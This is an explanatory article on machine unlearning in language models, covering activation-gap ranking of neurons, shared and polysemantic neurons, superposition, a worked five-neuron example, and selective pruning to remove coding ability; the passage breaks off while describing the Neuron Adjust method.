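# Finding knowledge to unlearn by comparing neuron activations, and the problem of shared neurons

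## Unlearning, neurons and shared neurons: the background

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. The chosen data might be a person's phone number, a copyrighted novel or instructions for a cyberattack. One family of unlearning methods begins by searching the network for the unwanted knowledge. Researchers run the model on data it should forget and on data it should keep, compare how strongly each neuron responds to the two, and edit the neurons whose responses differ most. Many neurons serve several functions, so editing one can damage the model's general ability, but sparing it may leave the unwanted content in place.

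### What unlearning is for and what counts as success

Language models memorise parts of their training text, including personal details. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) give privacy law (the "right to be forgotten"), copyright claims and malicious use as reasons for removing some of it. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives a privacy example, a person who appears in only one Wikipedia article but about whom a model can still answer questions. Other work targets abilities. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) try to remove knowledge that would help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The direct remedy would be to delete the unwanted text and train the model again, but in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) rule this out for current models because of its cost.

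Unlearning experiments use a forget set, whose influence the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should perform as well as before. For the TOFU benchmark, GPT-4 generated profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned models on all the profiles. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset. The task is to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while keeping what they learned about the rest. Because the authors are fictitious, the models cannot have learned about them anywhere else.

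With the same set-up, anyone can fine-tune a second model on the retain set alone to get a reference standard, which shows how a model behaves if it was not trained on the forgotten authors. If D is the full training data and F is the forget set, the unlearned model should behave like one trained only on D without F. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) defines the standard a little more carefully, as a distribution of models, because two training runs on the same data produce somewhat different networks.

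Maini and colleagues turn the standard into a statistical test. For each question in the forget set, they compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. They then compare the unlearned model's ratios with the retain-only model's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how much two distributions differ. A high p-value means that the test detects no significant difference between the models. On the smallest forget set, none of the four unlearning methods they tried produced a p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05.

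Matching the retrained model is a different aim from scoring as low as possible on the forget set. A model that never saw a particular news article can still answer some questions about it, from other reporting or by a good guess. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song et al., 2026) reports scores on MUSE-News, a benchmark in which a model must forget a body of news text. On questions about that text, the original model scores 64.43 and the retrained model 31.70. Gradient ascent, a simple method that runs training in reverse on the forget set, lowers the score to 0.00. Judged by the forget score alone, it would rank above the retrained model, but it also scores 0.00 on the retain set, where the retrained model scores 56.02.

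Cong and colleagues also state the point mathematically. Suppose the retrained model would assign probability ρ to some group of answers, and an unlearning method lowers that probability to at most α, where α is smaller than ρ. The total variation distance between the retrained and unlearned models, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers, is then at least ρ − α. If ρ is 0.30 and α is 0.05, the distance is at least 0.25. Overshooting can also harm privacy. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) warns of a "Streisand effect", in which a model's odd behaviour around the deleted material reveals what was deleted.

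However, retraining a full-size language model to obtain the reference is usually too expensive. Qiu and colleagues therefore use a looser goal, which is that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. Much of the literature reports low forget scores with a similar goal in mind, but a lower score is not necessarily better.

### How unlearning methods change a model

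Training adjusts a network's weights, also called parameters, to lower a loss, which is a penalty that is small when the model gives the correct next token a high probability. Gradient ascent raises the average loss L on the forget set but does not protect the rest of the model. Gradient difference adds that protection by minimising −L(forget) + L(retain). A related objective replaces the second term with a penalty for deviating from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

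Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget-set answers as examples of output the model should avoid. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, which restrains how far the weights move. Other methods train the model to answer "I do not know", or change its internal activations. Representation misdirection (RMU), for example, pushes the activations that forget data produce towards a fixed random direction.

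A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a pair of small trainable matrices that sit alongside a model's frozen original weights, so fine-tuning adjusts far fewer numbers and takes less compute. But Qiu and colleagues note that it has a weakness for unlearning, because the original weights don't change and anyone who switches off the adapter can recover the content.

These objectives specify how the weights should change. Researchers choose which weights to change separately, and they can combine almost any objective with any method of choosing the weights.

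### A feed-forward layer as a sum of memories

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, alternates attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an interpretation of them that much of the later work adopts. The layer receives a vector x, which represents the text so far, and computes (leaving out constant terms)

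FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

Each kᵢ is a key, a learned vector whose product with x is large when the input fits a certain pattern. f is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The resulting number mᵢ is the activation. It multiplies the value vector vᵢ in the output, so a neuron with zero activation contributes nothing. A neuron consists of a key, its activation on a given input, and a value vector. An edit can change the key, scale down the activation, or rewrite the value vector. Some studies instead use "neuron" to mean one input dimension of a weight matrix. For the matrix whose rows are the value vectors, both definitions refer to the same units.

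Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. They sampled 160 neurons and retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the fragments and found at least one for every neuron. A neuron in layer 13 responded to text ending in a time range, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. The value vectors carried information about the next token, at least in the upper layers. There, the token a value vector favoured most matched the token that actually followed the neuron's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, against 0.0004% by chance.

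Many searches for facts begin in these layers because a unit that detects a context and promotes the right continuation looks much like a stored fact. Das and Roy describe two influential steps in this search. Work on "knowledge neurons" tied individual units to particular factual predictions. ROME, a 2022 method, intervenes on a model's components to find those involved in recalling a fact, then edits the fact there.

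The original experiments also give reasons for caution. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer (10% to 50% of them), and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. Most outputs combine the predictions of many neurons, so searching for one fact may turn up many that each contribute a little to it.

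### Locating first, editing second

Localisation means choosing the neurons or weights thought to hold the target knowledge before editing them. The method that needs the least compute uses activations alone. Researchers record a neuron's typical activation, such as its average over all tokens, on the forget set and on the retain set. The difference or ratio between the two is the activation gap. Gradient attribution scores a neuron by how much a change in its activation would change the probability of the target output. This measures the neuron's effect more directly but requires a backward pass through the network. A third approach intervenes on the model. LOCUS, Das and Roy's method, copies activations from a harmless prompt into a closely matched harmful one and measures how far the unwanted ability drops.

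Researchers hope, first, that editing only the weights that hold the target will have fewer side effects, since the rest of the model should keep working. LOCUS offers recent evidence for this. On WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, it cut the accuracy of the model Qwen3-8B from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of its general performance. Gradient ascent over the whole network cut accuracy to a similar 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Allowing LOCUS to edit 1% of the parameters achieved most of the forgetting. Raising the share to 5% lowered accuracy by another 2.4 points but reduced general performance by more than 4 points. LOCUS also uses other safeguards for general ability, so its results cannot be credited to localisation alone. The ability was also only partly concentrated, as the most important 20% of components accounted for about 58% of the measured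 effect and the rest was spread across many less important ones.

The other hope is to erase knowledge from a model's weights rather than obfuscate it. Boglioni and colleagues use "obfuscate" for cases where the model stops producing the content but still holds it. Relearning, the return of removed knowledge after a little further training, is a common sign of obfuscation. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, observed relearning in two-layer networks small enough that they could read the learned rules from the weights. Gradient ascent stopped these networks from recognising a chosen logical rule but left the pattern of weights for it almost exactly in place. Training on examples of the rule restored recognition after a median of 7 passes through the data, and in nearly half the runs, training on unrelated rules also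 restored it. An edit aimed at the weights that store the knowledge should do better, provided it hits them. Boglioni and colleagues call the degree to which it does so localisation precision.

Both hopes depend on the assumption that knowing where a model stores knowledge improves unlearning. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) object in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that earlier researchers took this for granted and focused on designing ways to locate the knowledge.

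### Neurons with more than one job

*Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues on an image-recognition network, describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was detecting some subtle resemblance between cats and cars, and concluded that it was not. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example for language models, in which one neuron might respond to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names.

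The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features (things it can represent) than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping patterns of neurons. Similarly, an octave on a piano has only twelve keys, but a player can form twenty-four major and minor triads (three-note chords) because the chords share keys. E, for example, belongs to C major, A minor and four others. Suppose the keys are neurons, the chords are features, and somebody wants to remove C major. Disabling G leaves C and E sounding, so a listener may still recognise the chord, and it also spoils five other chords. Disabling all three keys silences C major but damages twelve of the remaining twenty-three chords.

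Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that any one input involves only a few of the features, so most possible collisions never happen. Rare features are therefore natural candidates for superposition. This matters for unlearning because a private person's details are about as rare as anything in the training data. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the main early study of the idea, used very small artificial networks. It presents superposition itself as more likely to carry over to real models than its detailed geometry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

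Researchers disagree about how much trouble this makes for work on single neurons. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), a study of image generators, judges neuron-level localisation insufficient for precise removal. It instead uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a larger set of rarely active features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports in its title that plain neurons are almost as easy to interpret as these features.

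Entanglement is how much the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept share structure in the network. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) names two factors behind the difficulty of unlearning, entanglement and how strongly the model memorised the forget set. Maini and colleagues saw the effects of entanglement in TOFU. As one model unlearned a group of fictitious authors, its answers about the other fictitious authors got much worse, those about real authors less so, and those about general world facts hardly at all. The overlap is not always where a person would expect it. *PrivUn* (2026) found that forgetting some people's details also affected other people's, and that the spread did not follow social ties between them.

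A shared neuron is one that matters for both the forget set and the retain set. It need not be polysemantic. A neuron that responds only to the format of a phone number has a single meaning, but it is equally useful for a private individual's number and a public helpline's. Its activation may be similar on both sets, and such shared neurons can make a ranking by activation gap unreliable even in a network of five neurons.

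## A worked example: five neurons, two datasets and three rankings

Suppose a model has memorised the contact details of private individuals. The forget set consists of short records of their names and phone numbers, and the retain set is ordinary encyclopaedia prose. A researcher runs both sets through the model and records each neuron's average absolute activation for each set. The example has five neurons, each a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, and their activations are hypothetical.

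Neuron A responds to the private details. B responds strongly to both datasets because it does a job required to process both, such as marking that a name has just appeared. C responds mainly to general prose, and D hardly responds to anything. E responds to the layout of a contact record, whoever the record is about.

The researcher needs one score per neuron and has three ways to compute it. The ratio is the forget activation f divided by r + 0.01, where r is the retain activation and the 0.01 prevents division by zero. The plain difference is f − r. The half-weighted difference is f − 0.5r, which penalises retain activity less. In both differences, negative results become zero. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) uses a ratio of this kind, and *U-CAN* (Wu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference with an adjustable retain weight.

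| Neuron | f | r | f / (r + 0.01) | f − r | f − 0.5r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (private) | 0.90 | 0.05 | **15.0** | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| B (shared) | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 0.20 | **1.10** |
| C (general) | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| D (quiet) | 0.04 | 0.001 | 3.64 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| E (format) | 1.20 | 0.30 | 3.87 | **0.90** | 1.05 |

From the same ten measurements, the ratio ranks A first, the plain difference ranks E first and the half-weighted difference ranks B first. How much this matters depends on how many neurons the researcher edits. If they edit two, the ratio and the plain difference both select A and E, while the half-weighted difference selects B and E. All three therefore select E, the format neuron, which doesn't store anyone's phone number.

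### Quiet neurons and loud neurons

A ratio doesn't show how large the activations are. D is 40 times as active on the forget set as on the retain set, and A only 18 times, so D would come first without the added constant. Adding 0.01 multiplies D's divisor by 11 but A's by only 1.2, which puts A ahead. Any constant below about 0.0013 would leave D first. A very large constant makes the ranking nearly the same as ranking by forget activation, and above about 2 the shared neuron B comes first. Besides preventing division by zero, the constant therefore affects how weakly active a neuron can be and still rank highly.

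Differences have the opposite bias. E ranks above A on the plain difference because its activations are larger, although it is only four times as active on the forget set as on the retain set. The top neuron also depends on the retain weight. It is B for weights below about 0.53, E from there to 1.2, and A above 1.2. We can tell that A is the right answer here only because the example labels the neurons in advance.

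In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) compared the same kinds of formula on an image classifier that had to forget 5,000 of its 40,000 training images. They scored neurons by multiplying each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, instead of using activations. They then reset the parameters of the highest-scoring neurons, up to 30% of the network, and retrained those parameters on the retain set.

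With the ratio, the classifier remained almost 4 percentage points more accurate on the forgotten images than a model retrained without them, so it had forgotten too little. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the ratio ranked neurons with tiny retain scores highly even when, like D, they mattered little to the forget set. With the better of two versions of the plain difference, the classifier's accuracy was within 0.7 points of the retrained model's on both the forgotten images and the test images.

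They also tried weighted differences, multiplying the forget score by 3, 5 or 7. This ranks neurons the same way as multiplying the retain score by about 0.33, 0.2 or 0.14, all in the range where B would come first. Test accuracy ended 1.5 to 2.5 points below the retrained model's, compared with 2.6 points when the ranking ignored the retain set. The experiment covers one network and one random choice of images, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

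A ranking that ignores the retain set can still work if the neurons with high activations are already specific to the target. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) ranks the channels of an image classifier, its counterpart to neurons, by their activation on images of the class to be forgotten. It edits only the end of the network, where channels tend to specialise. High activation was less specific to the target class when more classes shared the channels. In a network trained on 10 classes, the top quarter of the 512 channels carried 84% of the target class's activation and 19% of the other classes'. With 100 classes and the same number of channels, the figures were 64% and 25%.

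A researcher who edits every neuron above a fixed ratio, rather than a fixed number of neurons, also has to choose that ratio for each network, because a ratio of 10 can be strong evidence for editing a neuron in one network and weak evidence in another. Muizz and colleagues tested an older method that weakens each weight whose importance to the forget data exceeds a set multiple of its importance to all the training data. The best multiple was 8 on a dataset with 10 classes, 15 on one with 20 and 50 on one with 100. They measured failure as the gap in retain accuracy between the edited model and a retrained one, plus the accuracy remaining on the forgotten class. On the 10-class dataset, failure was 0.29 points with a multiple of 8. With a multiple of 15 and the other settings unchanged, it was 93.7 points, about the same as for the unedited network.

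### Choosing the retain set

E scores highly because the two datasets differ in layout as well as content. A comparison picks up any difference between the datasets, including ones the researcher did not intend. Suppose the researcher replaces the encyclopaedia prose with contact records for public helplines, and E's retain activation rises to 1.20 while the other neurons stay the same. E's ratio falls from 3.87 to 0.99 and its plain difference from 0.90 to zero, so A comes first on both. The half-weighted difference still ranks B first, since a better retain set does not correct a weight that is too low.

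A retain set can match a forget set in several ways. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) lists three kinds of "neighbour" data, using the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi as its example. Direct neighbours are people and things closely connected to Varchi. Indirect neighbours are comparable figures, such as the historian Leonardo Bruni. Syntactic neighbours share only the form of the question, so "When was Donald Trump born?" is a syntactic neighbour of "When was Benedetto Varchi born?"

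A retain set can match the forget set in topic but differ in form. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared questions that ask for a fictitious author's full name with other questions in the TOFU benchmark. Syntactic similarity was 0.23 for other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and 0.45 for full-name questions about different authors. If the retain set contained only the birthplace questions, a neuron that responds to any request for a name could be mistaken for one that stores the names to be unlearned.

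The right match also depends on what the model should forget. If it should forget a person's phone number but remember their public career, the retain set needs text about that career. A neuron that responds to the person's name will then correctly appear shared. If the model should forget everything about the person, including that text would wrongly protect the neuron.

There is little direct evidence on how much matching improves the choice of neurons, but there are related results from training. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) used a matched neighbour set as retain data in two versions of gradient ascent, then replaced it with general Wikipedia text. The score on neighbouring knowledge fell from 0.584 to 0.564 in one version and from 0.616 to 0.603 in the other. Both drops are small, and the neighbour data guided the weight updates rather than a search for neurons.

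### What an average leaves out

The example uses absolute values because signed averages can mislead in two ways. A neuron whose activation is 1 on half of the forget tokens and −1 on the other half has a signed average of zero, even though it is active on all of them. Another neuron might average −0.5 on the forget set and −1.5 on the retain set. It is three times as active on the retain set, but subtracting the retain average from the forget average gives +1.0, which makes it look private.

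This cannot happen with ReLU. GELU, a smoother function that many newer models use, produces small negative activations. Some studies use "neurons" to mean the inputs to a weight matrix, which can also be positive or negative. Muizz and colleagues had this problem when they moved their method to a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images. Most neurons in its later layers had negative averages. The method repeatedly weakens the top-scoring neurons, but weakening a negative neuron moves its average up towards zero, so its score rose and the next round selected it again.

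Absolute values solve this by treating zero as the neuron's resting state, but they are still averaged over all tokens. D's 0.04 could come from a activation of about 0.04 on every token, or from an activation of 4.0 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest. If that one token comes just before the phone number, D may be the neuron the researcher wants, even though its average looks negligible. Averaging only over the tokens where the model recalls the number would reveal it.

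One alternative is a score that doesn't depend on the scale of a neuron's activations. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by how strongly they activate a neuron, then scores the neuron by average precision, which is high when the sentences about the target concept come at the top. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by 100 would not change its score. However, if B's activation were 2.00 on every private record and 1.80 on every other text, B would get a perfect score even though it is almost as active on the other texts.

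Averages also don't show how much a neuron's responses to two kinds of text overlap. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) treated each component of a layer's output vector in GPT-2, an early language model, as a neuron. They selected the 30% of neurons most active on positive film reviews and the 30% most active on negative ones. The two groups overlapped by more than 60%, whereas two random selections of that size would share about 30% of their members.

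Some neurons responded to several categories of text, but in partly separate ranges of activation. For these, Haider and colleagues set the activation to zero only when it fell within the target category's range, which did less damage to other categories than silencing the neuron completely. Other neurons had ranges that overlapped completely. Neuron B's averages of 2.00 and 1.80 are compatible with either pattern, so the researcher would need the full distributions to know whether such an edit could work.

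### Responding to content and causing its recall

Even a perfect record of activations shows only what a neuron responds to. The neuron's effect on the output also depends on its value vector. If one unit of activation in A raises the score of the phone number's first digit by 0.1, and one unit in D raises it by 5, then A contributes 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09 and D contributes 0.04 × 5 = 0.20. D's effect is more than twice A's, although its activation is less than a twentieth as large.

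Muizz and colleagues found a large difference of this kind in the vision transformer. They first counted only positive activations, to avoid the problem with negative averages. The edited model was still 95.4 points from the retrained model, barely closer than the unedited one at 98.1. They then scored the same neurons by their direct contribution to the model's score for the target class, which reduced the distance to 11.5 points. This calculation includes each neuron's outgoing weights but ignores effects that pass through later layers, so it only approximates the neuron's causal role.

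*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese and English in 17 language models. It ranked neurons by gradient times activation, a form of gradient attribution, and silenced the top ones. In all 17 models, silencing the "Chinese" neurons damaged Chinese more than English. In 12 of them, the corresponding effect of silencing the "English" neurons was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study also compared this ranking with one based on the size of activations. The only conclusion that held under both rankings was that most models have some language-specific structure that a search can locate. The choice of ranking affected which language that structure belonged to and how cleanly it separated.

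*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges claims about features on a six-level scale. The weakest claim is that a layer's activations contain some information about the feature. An activation gap supports a claim of about this strength. A claim that the model uses the feature requires an intervention, such as silencing the feature and observing a change in behaviour.

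Causal scores still require a retain set. The model might recall phone numbers only after E helps it recognise the layout of a contact record. Silencing E would then stop the recall and give E a high causal score, but it would also stop the model from completing records for public helplines. The private number might still be in the weights, available to anyone who asked for it in a full sentence. Researchers therefore have to compare causal effects on the two datasets, just as they compare activations, and again choose between ratios and differences.

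### Two neurons with overlapping patterns

Each of the five neurons had a single role, although B's role served both datasets. In superposition, however, a feature is a pattern across several neurons, which *Toy Models of Superposition* treats as a direction in the space of activations. In a layer with two neurons, for example, a private feature might produce the activations (0.6, 0.8) and a general feature (1, 0). Both patterns have length 1. Their overlap is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, on a scale where 0 means they are at right angles and 1 means they are identical.

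Neuron 2 has an activation of 0.8 for the private feature and zero for the general one, so it ranks first by a wide margin under all three formulas. It is also the better neuron to edit. Setting it to zero leaves the general feature unchanged and reduces the private feature to (0.6, 0), which keeps 0.6² = 36% of its squared length. Setting neuron 1 to zero would destroy the general feature and leave 64% of the private feature's squared length.

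The researcher could edit the direction rather than a neuron, by subtracting from every activation pattern its component along (0.6, 0.8). This removes the private feature completely and changes the general feature from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), reducing its squared length by 36%. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that, in general, if two features overlap by ρ, removing one direction leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. These percentages measure signal strength inside the layer and do not translate directly into lost accuracy, because later layers may ignore a weak signal or amplify it.

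Overlapping directions are a different problem from neurons that respond to several features. If the private pattern were (0.71, 0.71) and the general one (0.71, −0.71), both neurons would respond equally strongly to both features, and every activation gap would be zero. But the two patterns would be at right angles, so removing the private direction would not affect the general feature. Shi and colleagues use a rotation like this to show that polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. In such a network, the researcher needs to search for directions instead of neurons.

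When the directions do overlap, a less obvious edit can still separate them. In the original example, the researcher can subtract 0.75 times neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's, then set neuron 2 to zero. The private pattern then gives 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, and the general pattern remains (1, 0). However, the edit amplifies some other patterns by up to 25%. Samanta and colleagues prove that any linear edit that removes one feature and keeps the other exactly must amplify some pattern by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the overlap. That factor is 1.25 for an overlap of 0.6 and about 3.2 for an overlap of 0.95. If the two features lie on the same axis, no linear edit can separate them.

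So far the layer has held two features in two neurons, but superposition means having more features than neurons, so we add a third with the pattern (0, 1). The edit that protected the general feature turns this one into (−0.75, 0), a negative version of the general feature. Removing one direction from a two-neuron layer with a linear edit leaves only one dimension, which cannot hold both of the other features separately.

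Better scores and better data could correct the mistakes about D and E, which come from an arbitrary constant, an average over the wrong tokens or a poorly matched retain set. They could also stop B from ranking first. But B accounts for 45% of all activation on the forget set and 49% on the retain set. If B carries part of the private content, keeping it leaves that content in the model, and silencing it removes a function that the retained text needs. Knowing exactly what B does would not change that, and in the two-neuron layer every formula already chose the better neuron.

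## Removing coding ability by pruning neurons with high activation ratios

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) applied the ratio score from the worked example to real language models, to remove a whole skill rather than a private fact. Their method, selective pruning, deletes the neurons with the highest ratios. They wanted a model to lose its ability to predict computer code but keep its ability to predict other text. They chose coding because it is a powerful skill with good datasets and can be studied with little risk.

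### Four measures of importance and a pruning loop

Most neurons have an activation near zero on most inputs. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore treat zero as a neuron's resting state and assume that a neuron carries information when it departs from zero. They tried four ways to measure that departure over a dataset:

- frequency, the share of activations above zero
- mean absolute activation, the average size with the sign ignored
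- root mean square, the square root of the average squared activation
- standard deviation, the typical distance from the neuron's own mean

Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 4. Its activation frequency is 0.25, its mean absolute activation is 1, its root mean square is 2, and its standard deviation is about 1.7. For a neuron with an activation of 1 on every token, the same measures are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The two neurons have the same mean absolute activation but differ on the other three measures. In the experiments, the choice of measure made little difference for some models and a substantial difference for others. Mean absolute activation performed well most reliably, so it became the default.

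Each measure can replace the average activations in the ratio score. The procedure computes the scores from a sample of 100,000 next-token predictions, then deletes the top-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons (hidden units) by setting their incoming and outgoing weights to zero. It rescores the remaining neurons in the pruned model, deletes another 2%, and repeats this until none are left after 50 steps. Someone using the method would stop much earlier, but the full run shows the trade-off at every stage.

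The measurement is repeated because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a deleted part, but repeating it helped only slightly. On OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, pruning the same number of neurons in a single step worked about as well at first. With heavier single-step pruning, coding performance sometimes rose as more neurons were removed.

### What the pruning cost

The forget set was GitHub code in many programming languages. The retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, without the parts labelled as coming from GitHub. Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is right. On OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model in the study, coding accuracy had fallen by about 35% when general accuracy had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when general accuracy had fallen by 20%. Coding accuracy therefore fell about seven times as much as general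 accuracy up to the first of these points, but only about three times as much between the first and the second.

These results gave later work a baseline, but a model that has lost a fifth of its general accuracy is of little practical use. Pochinkov and Schoots also ask whether the model lost its knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle text laid out like code. Neuron E in the worked example is ambiguous in the same way. They expected pruning to eradicate a skill more often than other methods do, but they did not test whether the model could relearn the skill because of the cost of retraining.

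Pochinkov and Schoots also used the ratio to make models produce fewer toxic comments. In Llama 2 7B, they pruned 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in one step. The share of toxic outputs fell from 1.5% to zero, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 33.6 to 33.0. After two steps of this size, however, the MMLU score could drop to zero and the text became garbled. They suspected that the second step had deleted a few "critical neurons" with very large activations, which the network needs to keep its signals at the right scale. The ratio ignores the size of activations, so it doesn't prevent these neurons from being pruned.

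### Feed-forward neurons, attention neurons and dropout

To compare parts of the network, Pochinkov and Schoots recorded the largest gap between the fall in coding accuracy and the fall in general accuracy during the 50 steps. An attention neuron here is one component of an attention head's result before the layer applies its output matrix. Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on any one neuron.

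| Model | Dropout rate | Gap, feed-forward neurons | Gap, attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 0.1 | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 0.1 | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | none | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Pruning feed-forward neurons worked better than pruning attention neurons in the three models trained with dropout. In Pythia, which was trained without dropout, the two worked about equally well. This surprised Pochinkov and Schoots, who had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate by spreading each one redundantly over more neurons. They proposed instead that dropout makes feed-forward neurons more task-specific, and suggested applying it to attention neurons during training to get the same benefit.

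The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. Only one of the four model families lacks dropout, and the families differ in other ways. OPT uses a different activation function from the rest, Galactica has no bias terms, and RoBERTa fills in missing words while the others predict the next one. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without dropout.

A theoretical argument also supports the original expectation. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) treats a network as a noisy channel in which dropout erases a fraction D of the neurons in each layer. Without redundancy, the information that survives N layers shrinks in proportion to (1 − D)^N, so a dropout rate of 0.1 would leave about 35% after ten layers. If each piece of information is spread over several neurons, later layers can repair the losses and about 90% survives, so dropout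 should favour polysemantic neurons.

Experiments on small networks suggest how both sides could be partly right. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), raising the dropout rate steadily reduced the effective number of features a network represented, by up to half. The proposed explanation is that each feature takes up more neurons, leaving room for fewer features. Having fewer features would reduce collisions between skills, but pruning any one feature would mean deleting more neurons. The networks had at most 128 hidden neurons and solved artificial logic tasks, so the results don't show which effect dominates in a language model.

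### How separable are broad skills?

Pochinkov and Schoots found it harder to remove Python while keeping code in general than to remove code while keeping general text. One would expect this from shared neurons, because Python has functions, loops and brackets in common with other languages. Many neurons that respond to Python therefore also respond to the retain set, which lowers their activation ratios. Separating Python from other code was also difficult because their Python dataset is a subset of their general code dataset.

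The same problem appears between academic subjects. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) applied the ratio to Mistral 7B, pruning until accuracy on one kind of text fell by about 20%. This required removing 3.4% of the feed-forward neurons on average. Pruning for biomedical papers from PubMed Central also cut the model's score on professional medicine questions to 65% of its original value, as we would expect if both tasks use the same medical neurons. Other side effects are harder to explain. Pruning for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of the original, while pruning for the proceedings reduced it only to 78%.

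Pochinkov and colleagues also ran the search on a copy of Mistral with random weights. The pattern of shared neurons between subjects resembled that in the trained model, although the amounts of overlap differed. They took this as a sign that training refines a structure present from the start. The result also means a high ratio is weak evidence of stored knowledge. A network with random weights has no knowledge of medicine or programming, so its activation gaps can only reflect differences in the input, such as which words are common in each kind of text.

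A test with gradient attribution cast further doubt on the existence of separate Python neurons. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried instead to keep a model's skill at Python and discard the rest. They removed the components of Llama-3.2-1B that seemed to matter least for Python, then trained the smaller model on Python to recover lost performance. After moderate training, models with random components removed did just as well. They concluded that the relevant features did not divide into "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, at least not ones they could find with their attribution scores.

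This does not directly contradict the coding results, because Pochinkov and Schoots measured accuracy right after pruning, without letting the remaining neurons adapt. Some neurons may matter more for code at first, even if others could later take over their function.

In small networks trained on two groups of logic tasks, Michaud and colleagues pruned as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover the first group. A little further training could often restore some of the second group too, to an extent that depended on the random starting weights. The groups separated much better when they first trained the network on the tasks to be kept, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. After that, they could not recover the second group at any level of pruning. How well the groups can be separated therefore depends partly on how the network was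 trained.

### Shifting a neuron's value: Neuron Adjust

Deleting a neuron removes everything it does. Two methods from 2025 instead change a neuron only when its value is typical of the forget set. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) starts with neurons in Gemma-2b that responded strongly to programming keywords but also to numbers. Pruning such neurons to remove coding ability would probably harm arithmetic.

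Their method, Neuron Adjust, works on a hidden unit's pre-activation, the number that enters the activation function. It runs the model on both datasets and describes each neuron's values by two normal (bell-shaped) distributions, one with mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f for the forget set, the other with μ_r and σ_r for the retain set. It selects the neurons with the largest difference μ_f − μ_r, usually between 0.5% and 3% of them. While the model is answering a question, each selected neuron produces some value v, and the method computes how likely v is under each distribution. If the retain distribution fits v at least as well, v stays. Otherwise the method may replace it with

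v′ = μ_r − σ_r × (v − μ_f) / σ_f.

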